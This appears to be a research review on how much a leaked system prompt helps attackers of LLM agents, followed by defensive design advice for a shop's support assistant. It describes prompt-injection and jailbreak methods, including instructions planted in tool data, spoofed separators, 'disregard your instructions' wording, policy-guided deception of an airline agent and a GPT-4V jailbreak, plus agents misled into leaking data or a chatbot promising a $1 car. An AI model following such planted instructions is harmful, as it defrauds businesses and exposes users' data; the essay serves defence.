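These large gains may not come only from knowing the prompt, because the researchers also changed the wording of the attack. Without the extracted prompt, the attacker bluntly told the model to disregard its instructions, which developers train models to resist. With it, the attacker presented the sentence as a routine acknowledgement that the model had received some text, then pasted in the extracted prompt as that text. GPT-4o might have complied with the gentler request no matter what text followed.

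The missing control is the gentler wording with a wrong prompt. If W is the success rate that this would produce, ExtraHerO's gain has two parts:

76.67 − 13.33 = (76.67 − W) + (W − 13.33)

The first bracket is the value of having the right information, and the second is the effect of the new wording. Li and colleagues did not measure W. The output2prompt result is a rough substitute, because that method recovered almost none of the prompts' keywords, yet its text still raised the success rate to 40.67%. If W were 40.67%, the wording would account for about 27 percentage points and the information for about 36.

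Li and colleagues explain the success of the weaker extractions differently. They think an attack needs only the prompt's critical constraints and can succeed despite errors in the rest. This explanation doesn't fit output2prompt well, because the keywords they count include behavioural constraints.

However, the wording can't explain everything, because all six methods used the same wording and their success rates still differ by 36 points. The methods that recovered more keywords mostly did better, which we would expect if the information helped, but also if GPT-4o responded to how much the pasted text looked like a system prompt, whether or not it was the right one. In one example, a direct request produced only an offer to help with stock queries, which doesn't look like a system prompt. The researchers could test these two explanations with the data they have by checking how often the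 attack worked when the extraction had recovered nothing.

The paper also reports the improvement from the worst extraction method inconsistently. It is 6.67% in the text but 27.34 points in the results table (from 13.33% to 40.67%). The 6.67% can't be a relative increase either, because 40.67% is about three times 13.33%.

Even with a perfect control, the test would provide little evidence about serious attacks on current systems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and getting a chatbot to print a harmless sentence is very different from getting it to pay a refund that its instructions forbid.

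### Knowing the name of a tool

The same researchers ran a fairer comparison on six agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers. The attack came from a website and was meant to stop the agent from completing its user's task. Both versions of the attack began by telling the agent to disregard its earlier instructions. The uninformed version then told it to finish the task at once. The informed version told it to use a particular action, which another model had chosen from the extracted prompt as a way to end the task.

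Li and colleagues report that prompts extracted by ExtraHerO greatly increased the success of this attack. Their headline figure, an average improvement of 30.5%, compares ExtraHerO with other extraction methods, so it doesn't measure the gain from having a prompt over having none. The attack did less well on Browser Use, an agent that controls a web browser. The researchers note that an attacker could instead use a leaked command for opening tabs to send the agent to a page of the attacker's choice. This is a second way to use the prompt, but a fair comparison would also let an attacker without the prompt try a second approach.

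This is reasonable evidence that tool names help an attacker, because the two versions differ in little else. It would be stronger if the study had also tested a third attacker who guessed the names. The phone agent's commands are called "tap", "text" and "swipe", which are easy to guess, but a company's internal refund function may have a name that nobody would guess. Browser Use's code is on GitHub, so an attacker doesn't need to extract anything.

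### Right names, wrong names and no names

Two other studies did include wrong information. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced simulated workplaces, banks, travel services and chat channels for testing agents. The attacker plants a message in something the agent reads, claiming to be the user and asking for an extra task. The researchers varied whether the message named the user and the model correctly, got a name wrong, or gave no names. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a fictional bank's agent, with an attacker who wanted it to email him a customer's personal data. Both studies used GPT-4o for this test.

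| Names in the attacker's message | Success in *AgentDojo* | Success in Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.79% |
| Correct user only | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model only | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

Knowing both names raised the success rate by 1.9 points in the original test and 4.1 points in the bank test. The bank test increase was about a third, though from a low base. Wrong names halved the success rate in the original test but lowered it only slightly in the bank test.

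An attacker who isn't sure of a detail can therefore leave it out without losing much. A developer would gain more if attackers acted on false information, such as a decoy prompt, but a careful attacker would leave out anything he couldn't confirm.

A prompt might reveal much more than names, which may be among the least useful details in it. *PolicySniff* (2026), which infers an agent's approval rules from its activity on a shared graphics processor, points out that the AgentDojo result doesn't establish the benefit of knowing such rules. Suppose an agent pays bills below $100 without asking its user. An attacker who knows this will send a bill for $99, while one who knows only the user's name may ask for $500 and trigger a request for confirmation.

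The success rates are also out of date. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried the same kind of planted message on two 2026 models without added defences, using AgentDojo's banking tasks, and it never succeeded. Each model faced only 20 attempts, so the true rate for either could still be as high as about 14%. If generic attacks do now fail on the best models, we can't tell from the GPT-4o experiments whether reading the prompt matters less, because attacks fail even with that knowledge, or more, because only a tailored attack has a chance.

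### A leaked prompt in 2023

In the best-known experiment with a real leaked prompt, *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (2023), Wu, Li and colleagues extracted the system prompt of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could process images. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V not to identify real people from photographs. The researchers gave the leaked prompt to GPT-4 and had it look for weaknesses, write jailbreaks and revise them after each failure.

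The researchers tested the jailbreaks on 100 photographs of public figures. In English, direct requests and a standard jailbreak failed every time. Jailbreaks based on the leaked prompt got the model to name someone 59% of the time, and 99% after the researchers improved them by hand. These figures include wrong names, but the name was correct in 52% and 95% of cases, respectively. Without the manual improvements, the jailbreaks worked 5% of the time in Chinese and never in Thai.

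The rise from 0% to 99% overstates the leaked prompt's contribution, because the researchers also added invented scenarios that the standard jailbreak lacked. Running the automatic method with and without the leaked prompt gives a better comparison. Its success rate was 27% with the prompt, but without it the method found no working jailbreak within two rounds. The ExtraHerO test should have included this kind of comparison, although the researchers still didn't test the method with a wrong prompt.

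The weight this result deserves depends on the number of runs, which Wu and colleagues don't give. If the prompt made no difference and the true success rate was 27% in both conditions, there would be a 39% chance of three runs all failing, but only about a 4% chance of ten all failing.

They also found that a paraphrase of the prompt could be enough. If that is still true, hiding only the exact wording of a prompt would do little to prevent this kind of attack.

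### Customers who have read the policy

In customer service, an attacker may only need to tell the right story. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attacker called CRAFT that reads the agent's full policy before the conversation starts. One component picks out the rules relevant to the request, another plans a deception, and a third lists facts the attacker should avoid mentioning. For example, to cancel a flight that doesn't qualify for cancellation, the attacker might claim to have bought insurance and not mention that the ticket is basic economy.

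On 20 forbidden airline requests, with four attempts at each, CRAFT succeeded 70% of the time. A simulated customer who asked for the same things without any strategy succeeded 42.5% of the time, one who appealed to the agent's emotions 50%, and a well-known general jailbreak 35%. Even with three tries per request, the customer without a strategy succeeded on only 57.5% of requests, which is less than CRAFT's success rate with one try.

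This is closer to real fraud than printing a sentence, and it suggests that exception clauses are useful to an attacker. But CRAFT had both a planner and the policy, and those rivals had neither. A planner without the policy might also have produced the insurance claim, since it is widely known that insurance can matter when cancelling a flight.

Secrecy would help little here anyway, because much of the policy is public. An airline has to tell its customers when they can cancel. The attack worked because the agent accepted a false claim without checking it, and it would have worked just as well for someone who had learned the rules from the airline's website.

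The researchers also tested a shop's agent with a simple rule to verify the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive. Attacks got past this rule 6.7% of the time with GPT-4o and up to 46.7% of the time with a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The tasks differed from the airline's, so the results are only loosely comparable, but GPT-4o's low figure fits the idea that a policy with fewer exceptions gives an informed attacker less to exploit.

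### Copying the format

Some applications put special characters, called separators, around a user's message and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. Reading the prompt helps an attacker here because he can then type the separators himself, so that the model treats the rest of his message as instructions. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) notes that fixed separators become vulnerable once an attacker knows them.

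An earlier defence, in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025), picks a separator at random from a list for each request. The paper considers both an attacker who knows the list and one who doesn't. If the list has 100 entries, an attacker who knows it has a 1% chance of guessing the right separator on each attempt, and about a 63% chance of guessing right at least once in 100 attempts. An attacker who doesn't know the list has to guess the characters themselves, so keeping it secret provides some protection. But the list is in a public code repository, and an attacker might also get a separator from one of the model's replies and reuse it.

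The 2026 version therefore uses a random value to generate a new separator for every request. According to its designers, knowing how the method works gives the attacker no advantage. The random value is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and the developer can publish the rest of the prompt without making the separator easier to guess, though the model may still ignore it.

### Attacks that need no prompt

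Many attacks work without any knowledge of the target's instructions. JustAsk, the program Zheng and colleagues used to extract prompts, started with no information about the prompt or the defences. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), the attacker develops messages on a substitute model and uses them against other models without needing any information from the target.

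These attacks limit how much secrecy can help. If an attacker who hasn't read the prompt already succeeds 95% of the time, reading it can raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points.

Such success rates are possible against defences that looked strong in earlier tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Two of the defences rely on the text of the prompt. One marks off untrusted text with special characters, and the other repeats the user's request after that text. Against these two, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a program that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

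The attackers seem to have won mainly by trying many messages and learning from the results, which they could have done without knowing which defence was there. The researchers found no measurable difference between the kinds of attacks that worked with the prompt-based defences and the kinds that worked without them. The attackers' success therefore may not show that knowing the defence is extremely useful.

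Nasr and colleagues, citing Kerckhoffs, follow the usual rule in research on attacks against machine learning, that a defence has to withstand an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. The testers in *CommandSans* (2025), a study of a defence for email agents, had similar advantages. They could read the system prompt, the user's request and the inbox, and after each attempt they saw which parts of their message the defence had removed.

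The rule is a sound way to test defences because it prevents researchers from mistaking an attacker's ignorance for a defence's strength, but it doesn't show that keeping the prompt secret is useless. An attacker who has the prompt can rehearse in private, and so could be much less likely to get caught than one who doesn't, even if both eventually succeed at the same rate. Adversarial utility doesn't measure this difference, which matters most to the argument for secrecy as an extra layer of defence.

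### An experiment that would settle it

*PolicySniff* calls for testing the same attack on the same systems with and without the recovered information. Researchers could do this with complete applications built on current models and define success as breaking a real rule, such as getting a refund above the limit.

They would then assign attackers at random to four groups. The first would get the real prompt. The second would get a prompt of similar length and style but with the wrong rules and tool names, to show how much accuracy matters. The third would get an outsider's best guess at the prompt, based on the company's public website, and the fourth would get nothing. All four groups would have the same time, tools and freedom to revise their attacks. For automated attacks, the researchers should also make sure that the pasted text is the only wording that changes.

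A company can't stop outsiders from guessing its system prompt, so the best measure of what secrecy is worth would be how much more the true prompt helps an attacker than a guess does.

If the real success rates were 12.69% and 16.79%, as in the bank test of correct names, each group would need nearly 1,200 independent attempts to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

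The researchers should also count how many messages each attacker sent to the live application before succeeding, and whether ordinary monitoring flagged the attacker first. Secrecy would give the developer time to respond if attackers with the prompt succeeded equally often but needed ten messages instead of 500, and very little time if both groups needed about the same number.

### Harm outside the laboratory

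Press reports on the best-known leaks, from Bing in 2023 to WhatsApp in 2026, describe embarrassed companies and corrected mistakes, but no later attacks that used the leaked text. OpenEvidence went to court over an alleged attempt to copy its product, not over a break-in. The GPT-4V study did use a real product's leaked prompt to get around its safety rules, but the attackers were researchers.

These few cases are weak evidence that leaks are harmless, because an attack that relied on a leaked prompt might not be recognised as one. The attacker has no reason to mention where he learned a tool's name, and he could have copied it from a public collection months earlier without asking the chatbot about its instructions. Even if investigators found the prompt on his computer, they would have to work out whether the attack would have failed without it.

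Developers could make such cases easier to recognise by describing a fake tool in the prompt, under a name that appears nowhere else. If a stranger asked for that tool by name, the developers would have good reason to think that person had seen the prompt, and they could check what else the person had tried.

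## Designing an application whose instructions attackers can read

A developer can't be sure how much a leaked prompt would help an attacker, so she needs a design that stays safe after a leak. Suppose a shop wants a support assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop also lists goods from outside sellers, and each order record includes a dispatch note written by the seller.

### A version that relies on its prompt

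The developer gives the model a general tool for sending requests to the shop's API and writes this system prompt:

> You are the shop's support assistant. Be friendly and keep answers short. Send questions about assembly to the help pages. To look up an order or pay a refund, call the shop's API with the key EXAMPLE-KEY. Never refund more than $200. Only discuss an order with the account holder.

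This will probably work well in a demonstration, because honest customers rarely ask for anything the rules forbid.

If someone extracts the prompt, the exposed key is the most damaging part. An attacker who can reach the API can use the key from his own computer, and the $200 limit won't stop him because he is bypassing the model. He could also infer from the rule about account holders that the assistant identifies people by what they type, so a name and order number from a discarded parcel label might be enough to pass as a customer.

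Much of the design fails even if nobody reads the prompt. A customer who mistypes her order number may see a stranger's address. Someone who claims a manager has approved a $350 refund may get it. Someone else can ask for $200 five times and get back the full price of a $1,000 sofa, arguably without breaking the rule as written. A dishonest seller can put instructions for the assistant in a dispatch note, which the model will read when the buyer asks where her parcel is. The model can also refund $400 for a $40 lamp by mistake.

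### Moving the key to the tool server

The developer should start by replacing the general tool with two narrow ones, one that looks up an order and one that requests a refund. The model then outputs only the name of a tool, an order number and, for refunds, an amount. A separate program, the tool server, adds the key and sends the request. The server must also remove the key from any error message it returns, or the key will end up in the model's input again.

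OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use AI agents, recommends keeping credentials out of the model's input and replacing long-lived keys with short-lived ones limited to a particular task. The shop could issue a credential that works only at the refund service, only for one customer's session, and expires after a few minutes, so a thief who found it in a log the next day couldn't use it.

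This protects the key, but the model can still send the tool server a request for the wrong refund. OpenAI points out that access to a system doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised there.

### Checking every refund

The refund service should therefore check each request, whatever the model has concluded from the conversation. It needs to know who the customer is, and it should get this from the website's login session, because a customer can influence anything the model writes. Let c be the logged-in customer, o the order and a the amount requested. Let P be what the customer paid for the order, R what the shop has already refunded on it, and S the customer's total automatic refunds in the past 30 days. The service pays automatically only if all of these hold:

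- owner(o) = c
- a > 0
- R + a ≤ P
- S + a ≤ 200

The last condition stops the customer who asks for $200 five times. The service must also handle simultaneous requests one at a time, because two requests for $150 could otherwise both pass before either changed S.

The lookup tool needs the same ownership check. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discuss a similar chatbot for a furniture retailer. They suggest either asking for the customer's credentials when the model tries to take an action such as starting a return, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session. The shop here uses the second approach.

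A refund can satisfy every numerical limit and still be wrong. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier that amount, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. The shop can reduce this problem by requiring a reason for each refund that its own records support, such as a courier's report of a lost parcel or a warehouse scan of a returned one.

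After these changes, the shop can publish the $200 limit. A customer may still lie about $180 worth of damage, and the shop has to deal with that through random checks, photographs or returns, as it would with a claim made on a web form.

### Giving each tool less to do

The refund tool should only be able to send money to the card the customer used for the order. Then even an attacker who completely controls the model can't refund someone else's purchase to himself. The lookup tool should return the item, date and delivery status, but not the card details or full address. If customers want confirmation by email, the server can send a fixed message to the address on the account, so the model never needs a tool that can email any address.

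OpenAI advises companies to review tools in combination as well as separately. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they could let an attacker send the records out.

OWASP recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. Visitors who haven't logged in could talk to an assistant that can give the opening hours and return policy but has no account tools. An attacker who successfully injected instructions might get an embarrassing answer from that assistant but couldn't use it to issue a refund.

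### Sending large refunds to a person

When a refund would exceed the limit, the service should hold the request for an employee. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers a proposed action's effect, target and destination. The employee should see the amount, the order, the card and any earlier refunds, taken directly from the shop's database, because a customer who has fooled the model might also mislead an employee who sees only its summary.

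Human review works only if people have time to do it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions and that people stop reading requests they find annoying. If 60 of the shop's 2,000 daily refunds exceed $200, one employee can probably examine each of those 60, but she would soon approve refunds without looking if the shop sent her all 2,000.

### Checking the output with ordinary code

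A program can reject any tool request that doesn't fit a fixed format, such as one with words where the amount should be. It can also check the model's replies before customers see them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe attacks in which a chatbot's reply includes an image from an attacker's website. To load the image, the customer's browser requests an address that can contain her private data. The shop can prevent this by removing outside images and allowing links only to its own pages.

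The model may also tell a customer that her refund is on its way when the refund service has refused it. To avoid this, the server can write the refund status message itself, using the service's record.

Code is worse at catching promises. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe how an American car dealership's chatbot agreed in 2023 to sell a customer a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and called this a legally binding offer. A program can flag any price in a reply that doesn't match the catalogue, but it may miss a promise like "we'll make it right, whatever it costs". Another language model could look for such promises, but Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise against relying on a model alone to judge anything consequential, so that check should supplement the others.

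### What can stay in the prompt

The new prompt might tell the assistant to be friendly and brief, send assembly questions to the help pages, and explain that a person reviews refunds above $200. The shop can let anyone read this. A competitor might copy the tone, but it is already visible in every reply. A customer who learns the routing rule can go straight to the help pages, which does the shop no harm.

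The refund limit is still in the prompt, but only to help the model answer customers correctly. An attacker may get the model to state falsely that the limit is $5,000, but the shop won't pay that amount.

An instruction to send gold customers to a priority team can stay too, if that team's system looks up each customer's status.

### Small secrets that work

An application can use secrets and still be secure after its prompt is published, as long as those secrets, like keys, are hard to guess and easy to replace. One example is a marker that the server generates at random for each request, so a marker leaked in one reply is useless afterwards. The shop could put this marker at both ends of a seller's dispatch note. The seller wrote the note before the marker existed, so he can't fake the closing marker and add instructions after it.

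The model may still follow an instruction between the markers. Alizadeh and colleagues tested four defences on a GPT-4o banking agent, including one that put markers around tool results. In the larger of their two sets of tasks, none of the four fully prevented leaks of personal data, and the markers made the agent less useful even when nobody was attacking it. These tests used an older model, but a better random string wouldn't solve either problem.

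Secrets provide more protection when ordinary code checks them. Before paying a refund, the server could show the customer a button with the order number and amount, linked to a random code that works once. The code goes to her browser and never enters the model's input. Text in a dispatch note can lead the model to request a refund, but the server won't pay it until the customer presses the button. Her click shows that she agreed to the refund but doesn't prove that the lamp was broken.

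### Protecting the prompt from changes

An attacker who can edit a system prompt can change how the assistant treats every customer without having to trick the model, while one who can only read it still has to find a way to use what he learns. In the rebuilt shop, an attacker with edit access couldn't raise the refund limit, but he could tell the assistant to give customers a fraudster's phone number.

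In February 2026, CodeWall, a company that sells security testing, used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent got full read and write access to the database within two hours. Lilli's API accepted requests at more than 200 addresses, called endpoints, and 22 of them required no login. One of these stored users' searches. It handled the search terms safely but copied the names of the data fields directly into a database command, which allowed SQL injection.

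The database held Lilli's system prompts as well as 46.5 million chat messages. CodeWall says a single command could have rewritten the prompts to make Lilli give consultants subtly bad advice or ignore its safety rules. CodeWall reported the problem on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day.

CodeWall had a commercial interest in making this sound alarming, and it didn't report altering any prompts. It also claims that a modified prompt leaves no log trail, which is true only if the company doesn't record changes to its database. According to Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone had accessed client data beyond CodeWall's test. The case shows that outsiders could have changed the prompts, but not that anyone did.

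In May 2025, Grok posted about "white genocide" because someone had changed its system prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change got around xAI's existing review process. xAI promised to add further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Keeping the prompt secret would not have prevented the change, since the person who made it evidently had access.

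Wharton recommends access controls, version history, integrity checks, and a way to detect and undo unauthorised changes. The shop's developer could keep the prompt with the application's code and have the release system block any edit that a second employee hasn't approved. The release system would then sign the approved text with a private key. Each time the assistant loads the prompt, it would check the signature and stop if the text has changed.

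An attacker who breaks into the database can replace the prompt, but without the private key he can't produce a valid signature for the new one, even if he knows the original prompt, the signing method and the public key used for checking. The signature won't help if two employees approve a harmful edit, or if an attacker takes over the server that checks signatures. It also doesn't cover text the application adds for each customer, so dispatch notes still need their own protection.

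### Designs that limit a misled model

The refund service protects the shop's money, but the seller's dispatch note could still mislead the assistant in other ways. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents that handle untrusted text. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
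|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the sequence of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the data passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get his own document misclassified |
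| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, which reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the values the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which other software runs on the data | Corrupt the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the request made from that message |

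For the furniture chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider action selection and context minimisation. With action selection, the application compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out the closest match. This is very safe if every request on the list is safe to carry out, but customers with unusual problems get no help.

Context minimisation would let the model write a more natural answer. Suppose a customer asks about a table and adds instructions to offer her a huge discount. The application turns her message into a database search and deletes the original, and the model writes its answer from the search results. The model never receives the discount instructions, but it also can't respond to anything else she wrote, such as that she needs the table by Friday.

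Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe these drawbacks without measuring them, which makes them hard to compare. They recommend combining designs, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

### CaMeL and its cost

The best-known version of the design in which a model writes a program is CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and labels each value with where it came from and how the plan may use it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the developer's policies.

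Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a lamp that arrived broken. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch her orders, have the quarantined model identify the lamp, and request a refund for it. Only the quarantined model reads the dispatch note, which might cause it to pick the wrong order but can't add a step to the plan, such as emailing the customer's address to the seller. If the plan does include an email, a policy can require the recipient's address to come from her account.

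CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data may affect which branch of the plan the program takes but can't create a new branch. The interpreter enforces this, rather than depending on the model to ignore an attacker, so the guarantee still holds if the attacker has read the system prompt.

However, CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and a shop's customer may be the attacker. CaMeL can protect a customer from a dishonest seller, but the refund service still has to protect the shop from dishonest customers.

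According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the original results showed that CaMeL nearly eliminated successful injections in the AgentDojo test while keeping performance comparable. Newer results suggest a larger loss of performance, at least when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 112 professional tasks that required a main agent to delegate work to specialised ones. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's results before seeing any, so the researchers had to add descriptions of what each tool returns.

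The security evaluation used a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks on each model. Averaged across models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Without CaMeL, they succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

CaMeL may still be worth its drawbacks for a company using GPT-5.5, because CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. The researchers warn that a score of zero may reflect the particular attacks in the test, and that other researchers have found attacks that worked on every leading model they tried. The guarantee matters more to a company whose agent can transfer large sums than to one whose agent can only issue small refunds.

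### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that still succeeded exploited the way agents passed information to each other. In one demonstration, a main agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had the quarantined model summarise it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The first two agents followed their plans correctly, but the notification agent received the summary as part of its trusted instructions and added the attacker's email to its plan.

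Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this gap exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if some tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results to each other freely. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The main agent tells the notification agent to send "the provided content" and supplies the content as a variable that the notification agent's planning model never reads. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

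None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against multi-CaMeL. It lowered performance on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. The tests included no policies on how agents could use data, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' plans. An attacker who altered the summary itself would not have violated the guarantee.

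If the shop's assistant passes complaints to a separate refund agent, the developer should check for the same gap. She can avoid it by having the assistant pass an order number and a reason from a fixed list instead of a paragraph.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a developer can apply before choosing a design. It asks whether an agent, within one session, can do each of the following:

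- process untrustworthy input
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate with the outside world

Meta says that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. For example, an attacker who plants instructions in an email can steal the contents of an inbox only if the agent can read that email, access the private messages and send them out.

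The shop's assistant has all three. It reads customers' messages and dispatch notes, sees order records and issues refunds, so under Meta's rule it needs supervision. Employees supervise refunds above $200. For smaller ones, the shop could argue that the refund service is a reliable check because it always enforces ownership and limits. The shop would find it harder to argue that the assistant's written replies are reliably checked, which is a good reason to restrict links and images in them.

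The rule is easy to apply, but it guarantees less than CaMeL does. Meta presents no measurements and says that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for instance if a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't address ordinary mistakes, such as refunding $400 for a $40 lamp.

### Reviewing the prompt sentence by sentence

Before launch, the developer should give testers the complete prompt and the tool descriptions. She should then go through the prompt and mark every sentence whose disclosure would cause harm. It also helps to ask what would happen if the model ignored each sentence. For the shop's original prompt, the results would look like this:

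| Instruction | Harm if an attacker reads it | Harm if the model ignores it | Where the protection belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use this API key | Direct access to the API | Failed requests | Tool server |
| Never refund more than $200 | Very little | Excessive refunds | Refund service |
| Serve only the account holder | Reveals which lie to tell | Strangers see orders | Login session and both tools |
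| Be friendly and brief | None | Annoying replies | None needed |
| Send assembly questions to the help pages | None | Less helpful answers | None needed |

A reviewer who asked only about disclosure might have left the refund limit in the prompt with nothing else to enforce it.

Exposing some instructions would do harm only because customers would object to them. WhatsApp's instruction not to recommend data protection authorities is an example. A developer who finds such an instruction should consider deleting it, since moving it elsewhere would only hide it better.

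Testers should next bypass the model by logging in as an ordinary customer and sending their own requests to the tool server, including requests for other people's orders, negative amounts and many small refunds at once. This simulates an attacker who has complete control of the model. If the server rejects them all, that is good evidence that no wording in a conversation would have got them through either.

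They should then test the whole application by hiding malicious instructions in realistic dispatch notes. OpenAI recommends confirming that the control stops the harmful effect, and reviewing an agent again when it gains new tools, data or autonomy. For example, if the shop later lets its assistant change delivery addresses, the developer should repeat the review, because a thief could use that tool to redirect someone else's parcel.

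### Rules that code can't enforce

Some rules depend on what words mean, so the developer can't move them entirely into code. The shop may want its assistant to stay on the subject of shopping, describe products honestly, avoid insulting competitors and never tell a parent that a damaged cot is safe. A program can't recognise bad safety advice as reliably as it can recognise a refund of $201.

Another model can help enforce these rules, but it can also fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a classifier that checks whether a message to the furniture chatbot is about furniture. If someone combines a question about a sofa with an unrelated request, the classifier may let the whole message through. They also warn of "screenshot attacks", in which a user gets a chatbot to say something embarrassing and posts the result.

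Keeping these rules secret may still help somewhat, because an attacker who reads them knows what to aim for. But ordinary customers can also cause a failure by accident, so the developer has to decide how much harm a wrong answer could do. She might accept that someone will eventually get the assistant to write a rude poem about a competitor. For questions about the damaged cot, she could have the application show safety information written by an employee, or pass the customer to a person. If the model fails to recognize such a question and answers it anyway, the customer may still get dangerous advice, even if nobody has read the prompt.
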